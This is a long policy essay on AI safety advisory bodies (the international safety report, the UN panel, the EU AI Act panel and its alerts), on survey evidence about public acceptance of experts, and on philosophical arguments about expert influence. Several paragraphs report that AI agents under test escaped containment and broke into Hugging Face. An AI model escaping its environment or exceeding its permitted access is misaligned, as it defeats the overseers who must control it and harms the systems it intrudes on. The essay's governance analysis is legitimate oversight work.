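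An earlier proposal, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have given states much more control. To secure political support, it would have let an advisory council change a report's wording if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment, and dissenters could have added notes. Unlike under Bengio's rules for the safety report, a two-thirds majority of states could have softened a finding that every scientist on the panel accepted.

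### The EU panel and its independence rules

The EU's Scientific Panel has a narrower job that is closer to enforcement. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those duties, and the panel advises the office on which models pose large-scale risks and how to test them. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

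The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules and caps its membership at 60 experts. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of the few neighbouring countries in the EU's single market, with no more than three from any one of those countries. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. They recommended Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, as chair, but the Commission makes the formal appointment.

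During their term, experts may not be employed by a company that provides AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant facts about close relatives. The Commission must publish these declarations and can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. It pays experts only for specific tasks that the AI Office requests, and otherwise covers their expenses.

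These terms are stricter than those British ministers gave Matt Clifford, who kept most of his investments while he advised them. But the ban covers only current ties, so Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, can be a member. The ban also doesn't cover ties to philanthropic funders, so an expert whose salary depends on grants for AI safety research can serve. Excluding everyone with such ties would have shrunk an already small pool, so publishing the declarations is a sensible compromise that lets critics object to particular members.

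The AI Office has made Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, its lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* also lists him as a panel member. If he still holds both positions, he could vote to raise an alarm and then advise the office on whether to act on it. He could avoid this by staying out of one of the two decisions.

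### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. It can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (Article 90, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu) or meets the legal test for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities this test requires if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

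Members can prepare an alert without a request from the AI Office. At least half the panel plus one must then vote for it, or 31 people if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must identify the company's point of contact and set out the facts and the reasons for concern.

Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. The office can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model itself or require the company to reduce the risk. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability or have the model withdrawn from the market. The office closes the alert if it does none of this. If it acts, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

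The panel therefore cannot order a company to do anything, and the AI Office could take every one of these steps without an alert. But an alert requires the office to make a formal decision by a deadline, which makes it harder for officials to ignore a danger just because acting would be awkward, for instance during a trade dispute with Washington. The office can still ask for more information, and the two weeks do not start until it receives it. The regulation also does not require the office to explain why it closed an alert, although it must give reasons when it rejects a request from the panel for company documents. Requiring it to give reasons for closing alerts as well would be a simple improvement.

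There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work so far without mentioning one. The panel could have issued one confidentially, because the rules on publication allow exceptions for business secrets and don't mention alerts by name.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

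The panel has already influenced enforcement without issuing an alert. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported similar incidents. The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model providers on 2 August, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests are legally binding, and companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers.

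On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, met the panel to discuss loss of control. The members then contributed questions to a further set of requests, which the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

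Advice comes closest to authority here, because a company can ignore a question from Bengio in a published report, but the same question carries legal force in a request from the AI Office. Officials still decided whether to send the request, and they could have rejected the panel's wording. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that it does if such a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court rejected that view, an alert about an unreleased model might have no legal effect.

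### The choice of chair and the balance of views

Bengio was highly qualified to lead the safety report, but he was not neutral. Before Britain commissioned him, he had publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the rules then let him pick the writers. The best reply to this concern is that he also picked sceptics. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers in 2026 and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Together they have argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. But neither could overrule the chair, and the 2024 rules let only the governments' nominees record disagreement in footnotes. Extending that right to writers and senior advisers would show readers whether the sceptics' views had prevailed.

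The senior advisers come from several disciplines and include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, but the narrower scope of the 2026 edition limits how much use it can make of their range of expertise. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed it after extensive consultation, partly to complement the UN panel, which has a mandate to examine AI's wider effects. That division of labour is reasonable if the UN panel covers those effects. However, the panel's first thematic brief, in September 2026, was about the Hugging Face incident and the risk of losing control of AI, which falls within the safety report's scope.

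The three bodies also draw on some of the same people. At least ten of the EU panel's 60 members worked on the 2026 safety report: Bengio, two writers, a senior adviser and six informal reviewers. Five are current or former members of one research centre at Cambridge, according to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Some overlap was inevitable, but governments should not treat agreement among the three bodies as three independent opinions.

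### State influence and slowness

Britain has more influence over the safety report than any other state. It chose the chair, supplies much of the secretariat and owns the copyright. The secretariat coordinates edits after the governments' nominees have commented. Several of its staff work for the British institute, whose research and methods the report may need to assess. The chair's final say offers real protection against this, but an international secretariat would offer more.

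Keeping the report current is a harder problem. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If that figure triples every year, it will be badly out of date before the next edition. The writing team tried to address this by publishing two short updates between full editions in late 2025.

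The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which is fast for a body of 40 people. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that stopping this incident does not show people can reliably keep AI agents under control. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. They published an unedited advance version to have it ready for a meeting of world leaders.

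Europe was slower. At the end of July, a trade association for small technology firms complained that Europe's response to the break-in had been "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, and it used them within a month of getting them. But the panel's special meeting came almost three months after the incident, and the detailed questions followed four weeks later. The panel could have sped this up by issuing an alert, which would have required a decision within two weeks, but it apparently did not.

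### Whether governments have used the findings

Governments have promoted the safety report. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) presents the first edition to Australian readers, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* covers a session where ministers discussed how to turn scientific assessments into policy. None of this shows that a government changed a law, a budget or a test because of the report.

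Such evidence would be hard to find even if the report mattered a great deal. A good summary may mainly save officials time or stop a minister from making a false claim, and neither leaves much of a record. A law that matches one of the report's findings is weak evidence that the report influenced it, as with RAND's recommendations. The November requests are much better evidence of influence, because the Commission has confirmed that the EU panel contributed questions to them.

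### Authority, interests and control

Britain gave Bengio his authority over the safety report, with the agreement of the other participating countries. The General Assembly gave the UN panel its mandate, and the European Parliament and the member states gave the EU panel its mandate by law. None of these mandates authorised the experts to make policy.

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI. Open Philanthropy was one of LawZero's early funders. LawZero could gain standing and donations if governments took Bengio's warnings seriously. If it began to provide AI systems in the EU, he would probably have to give up either his role at LawZero or his seat on the EU panel.

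The public can see who sits on all three bodies and can read the EU experts' declarations of interest. Governments' nominees can record their objections to the safety report, and the Commission can dismiss EU experts who break the rules. Britain and its partners can replace Bengio as chair when they commission another edition, but he would still sit on the other two panels.

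## How public acceptance is measured

Surveys show that many people in Europe and the United States like the idea of experts making public decisions, and in experiments European voters tend to prefer ministers who know their subject. Because this research is about ministers or government in general, it can suggest, but does not measure, how people would judge a safety researcher such as Paul Christiano or Yoshua Bengio. Besides public acceptance, an expert in government needs the cooperation of the agency's staff and the support, or at least the tolerance, of politicians who can block or remove them.

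### The public, the staff and the politicians

The best evidence of public acceptance is a representative survey, with published wording, that describes the appointment and lets people say they have no opinion. Suppose 40% approve of an appointee, 10% disapprove and half have no view. Supporters outnumber opponents four to one, as they would if 80% approved and 20% disapproved, but the appointee has half as much support to rely on if a scandal breaks.

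An agency's staff know the job better than the public, and they can frustrate a new superior by leaving, refusing assignments or working slowly. An anonymous survey of the whole unit would show what they think, provided most of them answered. Resignations are weaker evidence unless the people who leave explain why. If 5 employees in 100 normally leave each year, 6 departures in the year after an appointment would mean little, but 20 would need an explanation. Reports of a staff revolt at NIST over Christiano's appointment included no such figures.

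Politicians leave better records of their views than the public does, because they vote, write letters, hold hearings and dismiss people. The White House's reported removal of Collin Burns is strong evidence that it did not accept him, whatever voters would have thought. A formal vote can be hard to interpret when it covers a whole list of people at once, as it did for the UN's AI panel.

Press reaction is a poor measure of acceptance for all three audiences, although people often use it as one. Reporters look for conflict, and the people who contact them usually feel strongly. Several articles may also repeat one original report, as happened after Burns left, which makes an objection look more widespread than the evidence shows. Coverage is more useful as a warning of what politicians are about to hear, and a critical story can create the opposition it describes.

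### Questions about trust

The simplest surveys ask people how much they trust various groups. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in different organisations to develop AI in the public's interest. About half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and about as many did in the US military. Respondents had the least confidence in Facebook. Zhang and Dafoe published the survey in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so its results are now mainly useful as history.

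Trust questions can be repeated cheaply, so they are good for tracking change. They are much worse at predicting how people will respond to an individual, because one person usually belongs to several groups. Christiano, for example, has worked for an AI company, founded a nonprofit and served in a government agency. Averaging the public's trust in those three kinds of organisation would not predict its view of him, since one affiliation might matter far more than the others.

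### Support for government by experts

To study public support for government by experts, Bertsou and Pastorella (2016), in *Technocratic attitudes*, analysed the answers of 26,227 people in 27 European Union countries to a 2008 survey. Respondents rated several ways of governing their country as very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad. One option was "having experts, not government, make decisions" according to what the experts thought best for the country.

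People who believed strongly in democracy were less likely to favour experts, as were people who trusted their government, parliament and political parties. High political trust cut the odds of favouring experts by slightly more than half, which would lower a 50% chance to about 32%. Support for experts may therefore partly reflect dissatisfaction with politicians, and it could fall if politicians became more popular, even if the experts did nothing wrong.

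Opinion varies greatly between countries. *Technocracy above partisanship?* (Vittori, Rojon and colleagues, 2023) collects World Values Survey results for 26 European countries. Support for the same statement ranged from 23% in Greece to 89% in Albania, with France at 51% and Germany at 56%. Over half of Americans rated decision-making by experts as fairly or very good, according to a blog post by Bertsou and Pastorella (2016).

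These percentages are weaker evidence about attitudes to AI advisers than they seem, because the statement describes experts replacing the government, which no AI safety researcher has done. Someone could reject rule by experts and still want a competent researcher to test AI models for ministers. Respondents may also have had different people in mind. Bertsou and Pastorella acknowledge that some might have thought of central banks, and others of EU officials or their own civil service.

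A single survey statement also cannot distinguish people who like expertise from people who think experts should rule. To separate the two, Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, built a scale with several statements each on expertise, elitism and anti-politics. The expertise statements include the claim that a country's problems require experts to solve them. The elitism statements include the claim that ordinary people don't know which policies are good for them, and the anti-politics statements express hostility to parties and politicians. Bertsou and Caramani then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers.

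About 12% of people across nine European countries fitted the technocratic profile, and the share was higher in southern and eastern Europe, at 13% to 20%. In most European countries, far more people than that approve of expert decision-making, so most of those who approve apparently do not hold the whole technocratic outlook. The 12% is a rough figure because it depends on which statements the researchers chose and how many groups their model allowed. *Technocratic Attitudes in the World*, by Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam, has since extended the research to about 17,000 people in 17 places, including the United States.

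More surprisingly, Bertsou and Caramani found that populists, who distrust political elites and want power to rest with ordinary people, also wanted more expertise in politics. So if the public is hostile to a safety researcher, it may not be because they oppose expertise. They might want an expert to test AI models but object to that researcher's former employer, funders or opinions.

### Experiments with imaginary ministers

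Experiments can show which of an expert's traits people care about. In a vignette experiment, respondents read a short description of a person in which researchers have varied one or two details at random. The groups reading each version should otherwise be alike on average, so any difference between their answers comes from the changed details or from luck. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary many details at once, usually for two people presented side by side, and respondents choose between them. The effect of a trait is the difference in how often respondents choose people with and without it, averaged over all the other details.

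*The Lure of Technocrats* (Panel, Paulis and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment run in July 2021 with about 9,700 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. Each respondent chose between two imaginary candidates for prime minister, then between two for minister of finance, foreign affairs, agriculture and education. The candidates differed in career, party membership, age, sex, family background and policy priorities. Some would follow the majority in parliament, some would follow public opinion, and some would rely on their own expertise. Candidates for the four ministries also differed in whether they had experience in the field.

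Relevant experience raised a candidate's chance of selection by about 4 percentage points. In the specialised ministries, sharing the respondent's policy priorities mattered more than any other trait. If the same holds for AI, voters would care more about a safety researcher's policy priorities than about their qualifications. Party membership lowered a candidate's chances in France, Italy, Poland and Spain, but made little difference in Britain and Germany.

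An earlier Spanish experiment found a much larger effect. In *The Will for Reason* (Lavezzolo, Ramiro and Fernández-Vázquez, 2020), expertise raised a candidate's chances of being chosen as finance minister by 30 points. Panel and colleagues suggest that wording explains part of the gap. The Spanish respondents compared "a renowned expert in economics" with someone who had no professional experience of the subject. Panel and colleagues avoided the word "expert" and described candidates only by their jobs, so respondents might compare a professor of economics with a professor of public law. A pollster who asks about "a leading AI safety expert" will probably find more support than one who lists the same person's previous jobs.

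The experiment's business leaders are the closest match to an appointee from an AI company. People in Italy, Poland and Spain preferred them to members of parliament, while people in Britain and Germany preferred members of parliament for the specialised ministries. The comparison is loose, because running a company differs from doing research for one, and the alternative to an industry researcher would normally be an academic, not a politician. But the split between countries is a good reason not to assume that Americans would respond as Italians do.

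Ministers also make decisions, while most of the safety researchers in government only advise or run tests. Bertsou separated these tasks in an earlier conjoint experiment, which Panel and colleagues summarise. About 7,400 Europeans chose between ways of making policy. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to choose a process if independent experts, rather than the national government, designed the policy. They also liked having experts carry out policies. Whether experts or parliament made the final decision had no clear effect on average, although people preferred experts to decide on climate policy.

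This is the best indirect evidence that the public would accept safety researchers in advisory roles, since designing a test or drafting a standard comes before the political decision. However, AI was not among the subjects, and the results for technical subjects were mixed. Respondents wanted experts involved in climate policy much more than in most other areas, but the difference for security policy was too small to be sure of.

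### How the appointing party changes the rating

People's opinion of an expert depends partly on who appointed him. In 2021 and 2022, Vittori and colleagues asked more than 20,000 people in 14 countries to rate two possible health ministers. Both men were 45, had studied medicine and had worked in paediatrics for several years. One had also been a member of parliament since 2010. Respondents first imagined the party they liked most making the appointment, and later the party they liked least.

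Respondents gave the man with no party ties an average rating of 6.89 out of 10 when their favourite party chose him and 5.56 when their least favourite party did, although his qualifications were the same. The gap was larger for the member of parliament, whose average fell from 6.47 to 4.46.

It is harder to say how much his career in parliament itself lowered his rating. Vittori and colleagues explicitly called only the independent man a doctor, and someone with more than a decade in parliament has probably treated fewer patients lately. Respondents also rated the two men together, so they could see which detail was meant to matter.

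An Austrian experiment avoided some of these problems by randomly assigning ministers' backgrounds. In October 2022, Marlier, Kaltenegger and Ennser-Jedenastik described new ministers of education and economic affairs to 3,072 people (*Why do people like technocrats?*, 2024). Each minister was described as either independent or a long-standing member of the conservative Austrian People's Party, and as having worked either as an office clerk or in a relevant job, as a headmaster or a company's managing director.

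Respondents rated the ministers' knowledge of the subject from 0 to 10. Relevant experience raised the rating by 1.4 to 2.7 points, and party membership lowered it by 0.2 to 0.4, except among people likely to vote for that party. Respondents also expected party members to win slightly more support for their reforms than independents would. An outsider may therefore seem more knowledgeable but less able to win support for reforms, which is a disadvantage for someone running a small testing body that ministers can ignore.

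Party cues would complicate any poll about Christiano. A pollster would have described him as a Biden administration appointee in 2024 and as a Trump administration official a year later. Democrats and Republicans might have changed their opinions of him between the two polls, although he was the same researcher at the same agency. A careful pollster would name the administration to only some respondents, chosen at random, and report the results for each group.

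Lack of knowledge makes opinions even less stable. In 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed more than 6,000 American adults and estimated that between about 3% and 7% had heard of effective altruism, depending on how strictly it checked their understanding of the term. Most Americans would therefore not have understood the objection reported at NIST without an explanation. A pollster could describe effective altruism as a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible, or as a movement with billionaire donors that worries about human extinction. Both descriptions are defensible, but they would probably produce very different levels of approval for the same appointee.

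### Designing a survey about a former AI company employee

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether having worked for an AI company affects public approval of an appointee. She tells her survey respondents that the government has chosen an AI scientist to lead its tests of advanced models. A randomly selected half read that the scientist spent the past four years at a leading AI company, while the rest read that the scientist spent them at a university. All respondents then say whether they approve of the choice.

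The second group needs to read that the scientist came from a university because people fill in missing details for themselves. If the researcher left out the employer, some people would assume that an AI scientist had come from an AI company, and the measured effect would be too small. Panel and colleagues gave every imaginary minister an age and a sex for the same reason.

She must then decide how many people to survey. For approval rates near 50%, a standard approximation for the number in each group is:

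n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the approval rate and d is the difference she wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the employer made no difference, chance would still produce an apparent effect in 5% of such surveys. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a true difference as large as d.

With approval near 50%, p(1 − p) is about 0.25. To detect a change from 50% to 55%, d is 0.05 and n is about 1,570 per group, or 3,140 people in total. A ten-point change needs only about 390 people per group, because doubling the difference divides the required number by four. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 people, split into two groups of 500, could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. The employer might therefore still matter to many voters even if such a poll found no significant effect.

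Conjoint experiments need fewer respondents because each person judges several pairs of candidates. The researcher's simple design would need about 2,450 people per group to detect an effect of 4 points, the size that Panel and colleagues found for expertise. Panel and colleagues detected it with roughly 1,500 people in each country. But one person's answers tend to resemble one another, so another answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from someone new.

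Comparing political parties would require a much larger sample. Suppose the researcher surveys equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans to find out whether the effect of the employer is five points larger among Democrats. She would need about four times as many people, or around 12,500, because she is comparing two differences, each measured in only half the sample. Many surveys are too small for this, so readers should be cautious when a pollster reports that only one party's voters care about an appointee's past.

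### What the result would leave unanswered

Suppose 55% of people approve of the university scientist and 50% approve of the one from the company. The researcher could conclude that company experience lowers approval somewhat, but half the public would still approve of the appointee. The five-point difference could also be the net result of two larger, opposing reactions. Some people may value company experience because someone who has helped build advanced models knows how they fail, while others may expect favouritism. If these reactions cancelled out, the average effect would be zero even though the employer mattered to many people. Asking separately how competent and how impartial the scientist seems would reveal both reactions.

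The result would also not show what would reassure the doubters. The researcher could test remedies that ministers and officials have used by adding versions in which the scientist sells all shares in the company or stays out of tests of its models. Each added version would need about another 1,570 people to detect differences of five points.

She would also have described only one imaginary company and one job. People might feel differently about a company they know, or about an adviser who still sits on its board. She also couldn't tell how long people would hold their opinions once politicians began to attack or defend a real appointee. She would have to ask an agency's employees themselves to find out whether they would work with the scientist.

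### Why approval does not settle legitimacy

Even a perfect survey would measure acceptance, not legitimacy. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Democratic AI is Possible*, their proposal for giving the public more control over AI. They judge the quality of a democratic process partly by whether the participants represent the population, know the issue and reason together, and whether outsiders can follow what happened. They assess separately, under trust, whether the public has heard of the process and regards it as legitimate.

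Public approval of an appointment should be measured separately from its legitimacy. If 70% of people approve of a government adviser because they do not know that he owns shares in a company he is testing, he still has a conflict of interest.

Popularity does not give an adviser authority. People who answer a poll do not appoint an adviser and cannot dismiss one if they change their minds. Bertsou and Pastorella found that people may also favour experts because they distrust elected politicians. A government that cited such support to justify giving an expert more power would be relying partly on public distrust of its own politicians.

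Informed people's opinions are better evidence about legitimacy. Ovadya and colleagues favour deliberative processes, in which a representative group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, hears evidence and discusses it before deciding. Such a group could question a testing body's director, its critics and an ethics lawyer, then recommend which ties to AI companies should disqualify a candidate. The group's recommendation would deserve more weight than a poll of people who had never heard of the testing body. But after several days of evidence, the group would know far more than other voters, so the government would still need an ordinary survey to learn whether the public accepted the result.

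## Arguments for and against expert influence

The simplest defence of AI safety advisers is that an elected government chose them. Critics reply that officials who cannot judge technical advice do not really control it, and that advisers' values affect their findings as well as their recommendations. Critics also object that these experts come from too narrow a community, although many potential replacements have ties to the companies governments want to examine.

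### Authorisation by an elected government

The defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Voters authorise an elected government to make public decisions.
2. The government may take advice from anyone it chooses, within the law.
3. Officials make the decisions, and advisers only inform them.
4. Therefore, a decision based on an expert's advice still carries the voters' authority.

The social theorist Stephen Turner's *What Is the Problem with Experts?* (2001) gives reasons to doubt that officials really make the decisions experts advise them on. Democratic discussion assumes people can assess one another's claims, but most people cannot assess an expert's. An official who can't assess advice can accept or reject it, but she can't correct it. Her adviser may have supplied nearly all the content of a decision that is legally hers.

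Turner groups experts by who accepts their authority. Almost everyone trusts physicists because their knowledge visibly works. Other experts persuade only a limited following. Some depend on foundations that pay them to win over the public, or on officials who have come to rely on them. AI safety researchers resemble the physicists when they show that a model can break into a computer, since anyone can see the result. A warning that future systems will escape human control is harder to check. According to *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter on the field's donors, such dangers may appear only in the future, so there is little useful feedback on which strategies work.

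Officials also depend on doctors and engineers, yet few people conclude that governments should stop consulting them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), lists several ways for a layperson to choose between experts. She can compare how they answer each other's arguments, find out whether other experts agree, check credentials and past record, and ask what each expert stands to gain. These checks give an official some control over advice she could not have produced herself. They work less well in a young field, where track records are short and the other experts may have learned from the same people.

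Disclosure solves only part of the problem. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight of AI systems requires overseers who can independently evaluate them, and that disclosure stops being enough as the systems become more capable. Human advisers present a similar problem. Publishing an adviser's shareholdings lets almost anyone judge the conflict of interest, but publishing her technical memo does little for an official who cannot follow it and needs a second adviser to assess it.

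Turning experts away would not make officials independent. They would still seek expertise from technology companies, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that these companies are not disinterested. The authorisation argument is therefore sound when officials have more than one source of advice and enough time to question it, but weak when one specialist is the only person in the office who understands the subject.

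### Knowing better and having a right to rule

A more ambitious argument is that safety experts should control which models companies may release. Its premises are that some people know much better than others how to prevent an AI catastrophe, and that those people ought to have the power to act on that knowledge.

The political philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being correct about what others should do does not give someone the right to make them do it. He calls the contrary assumption the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that a patient needs an operation, but she still needs the patient's consent. Estlund holds that political power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. In AI, one group of specialists worries most about extinction and another about discrimination.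 Giving either group power would settle, without a vote, a question that voters dispute.

The best reply to the democratic objection to expert influence is that some mistakes are permanent. Voters can normally remove a government that gets a policy wrong, but they could not do so after an irreversible loss of control over AI. If experts see the danger first, waiting for the public to agree may mean acting too late to prevent it.

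That is a good reason to prepare for emergencies, and a legislature can do so by giving a technical body limited powers in advance. American law already lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keep medical devices off the market and order recalls. Rost rates this regime strong on accountability, partly because the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions and Congress oversees the agency. Congress gave the agency these powers because of its scientists' knowledge, but the powers come from laws that elected representatives can change.

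Few safety experts who work with governments have asked to rule, so Estlund's objection applies mostly to smaller overreaches, such as a tester deciding how much risk the public should accept.

### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher and not the AI researcher Paul Christiano, offers a way to use experts without letting them rule. He developed it in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and later work. The argument can be put like this:

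1. Citizens should have an equal say in choosing their society's aims.
2. Working out how to achieve those aims takes knowledge that most citizens have no time to acquire.
3. Experts can work out the means without changing the aims.
4. Therefore, citizens can leave the means to experts and keep their equal say.

Citizens might decide, for example, that AI should not help anyone build biological weapons, and leave researchers to design a test for this. Because experts might not follow the aims citizens set, Thomas Christiano relies on competition between experts, and on people who understand part of a specialist's work and can explain it to politicians. An official with a scientific background might notice a weak test even if she couldn't design a better one.

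The claim that experts can choose the means without affecting the aims is doubtful. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists have to make value judgements even when they are only trying to establish facts. Evidence is never conclusive, so a scientist who accepts a claim risks being wrong. How much evidence she should demand depends partly on how bad the mistake would be.

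One of Douglas's examples is research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rats' livers and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. A pathologist anxious not to miss a cause of cancer could reasonably count borderline growths as cancerous, while one worried about needless regulation could reasonably leave them out. Testers of AI models face similar choices, such as whether to record a failure or a warning when a model completes four of the five steps of a cyberattack.

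In her later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that scientists' values can help determine how much evidence is enough but cannot replace the evidence. An adviser may therefore demand unusually strong proof that a potentially dangerous model is safe, but may not invent a danger because she dislikes the company.

### Two officials and the same evidence

Suppose two officials, Anna and Ben, have to decide whether to delay the release of a model. Both accept an adviser's estimate that it has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm. They agree on the cost of a delay, and assume for simplicity that delaying would remove the danger completely. A delay is then worthwhile if

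p × H > C, or p > C / H

where p is the probability of the harm, H is how bad it would be and C is the cost of the delay.

Anna counts the harm as 1,000 times as bad as the delay, so she favours delay whenever the risk is above 0.1%. Ben counts it as 100 times as bad, so his threshold is 1%. At a risk of 0.5%, Anna votes to wait because she expects a release to do five times as much damage as a delay, while Ben votes to release because he expects it to do half as much. Neither has misunderstood the evidence, and further testing would bring them to the same decision only if it moved the risk estimate below 0.1% or above 1%.

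Experts can sometimes end such a disagreement without changing anyone's values. If they found that a delay would remove only a tenth of the danger, both thresholds would rise tenfold, to 1% for Anna and 10% for Ben, and Anna and Ben would both release the model.

But an adviser can settle the matter without either official noticing. Suppose she weighs the harm as Ben does and reports only that the model is "acceptably safe". Anna would then approve a release she would have delayed if she had seen the number. The adviser has in effect chosen the aim, although her report looks like a statement of fact.

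In 1956, long before Douglas wrote, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed addressing this kind of problem by having scientists report probabilities and let others decide what to accept. Under his rule, the adviser would report 0.5%, and Anna and Ben would apply their own thresholds.

This helps a great deal, but the estimate depends on earlier choices, such as which attacks to try and when to stop testing. Defensible choices might give anything from 0.05% to 2%. Both officials would release the model at the bottom of that range and delay it at the top, so an adviser who picks one figure may also be making the decision. She should report the range and explain which choices matter most. Thomas Christiano's division of labour is still useful if experts, who can't avoid every value judgement, show officials the ones that would change the outcome.

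### The narrow-pool objection

If advisers' values affect their findings, it matters whether the advisers have similar values. One objection is that AI safety experts in government come largely from one community, whose members agree on which dangers matter most. On this view, a government that relies on them gives that community's priorities more weight than voters did.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give the fullest account of this community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They call it an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its intellectual roots are in effective altruism, longtermism and the study of threats to human survival. They examine four activities that hold the group together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

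Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the AI safety community's influence on its members with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a reading group at university, finds online forums about AI's future, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends her evenings reading safety papers that other forum members have posted. The community has influenced her reading, her choice of career and her idea of good research, though nobody has told her what to think. Members like her now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people need to understand how this culture combines moral convictions with claims of knowledge before they can evaluate those claims.

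This research explains how a shared outlook could form, but not how many government advisers hold it. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study rival communities in depth, so their account cannot show that the AI safety community is more closed than, say, academic research on AI ethics.

Funding is also concentrated. Leclerc's blog post *Closing the Gap* estimates that AI safety research received $110 million to $130 million in outside funding in 2024, about 60% of it from Open Philanthropy. The post also puts Open Philanthropy's contribution at $50 million to $63 million, which would be between 38% and 57% of the total. These are rough figures from a weak source, but on either estimate one funder supplied a very large share. The field had already seen the risk of relying on a few donors in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund closed after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

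Sympathetic observers have also noticed the isolation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, and that they escaped some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. Transformer depends on the field's main funder, so it had little reason to exaggerate this fault.

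Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, made the democratic version of the objection in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023). They argued that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which harms count or whose values a safe system should serve. Making a model follow instructions more reliably does not help someone harmed by those instructions. Lazar and Nelson therefore wanted safety work to study the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself.

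Part of the dispute is over what "safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses the simplest definition, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. That would include work on biased hiring software. But safety researchers often describe their field in terms of catastrophe from future systems, a narrowing that Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard as a mistake. Because of this narrower usage, a minister who asks for "a safety expert" may get a specialist in catastrophic risk without having decided that catastrophic risk should come first.

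### Replies to the narrow-pool objection

Experts can share an outlook without being biased. Most cardiologists think high blood pressure is dangerous because the evidence persuaded them, and a health ministry would not look for cardiologists who disagree. Safety researchers may likewise share a concern because they understand the technology. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, made loss of control a less speculative worry than it was when Lazar and Nelson wrote. But this reply supports only claims that evidence can settle, so it does not show that preventing a catastrophe should take priority over reducing discrimination.

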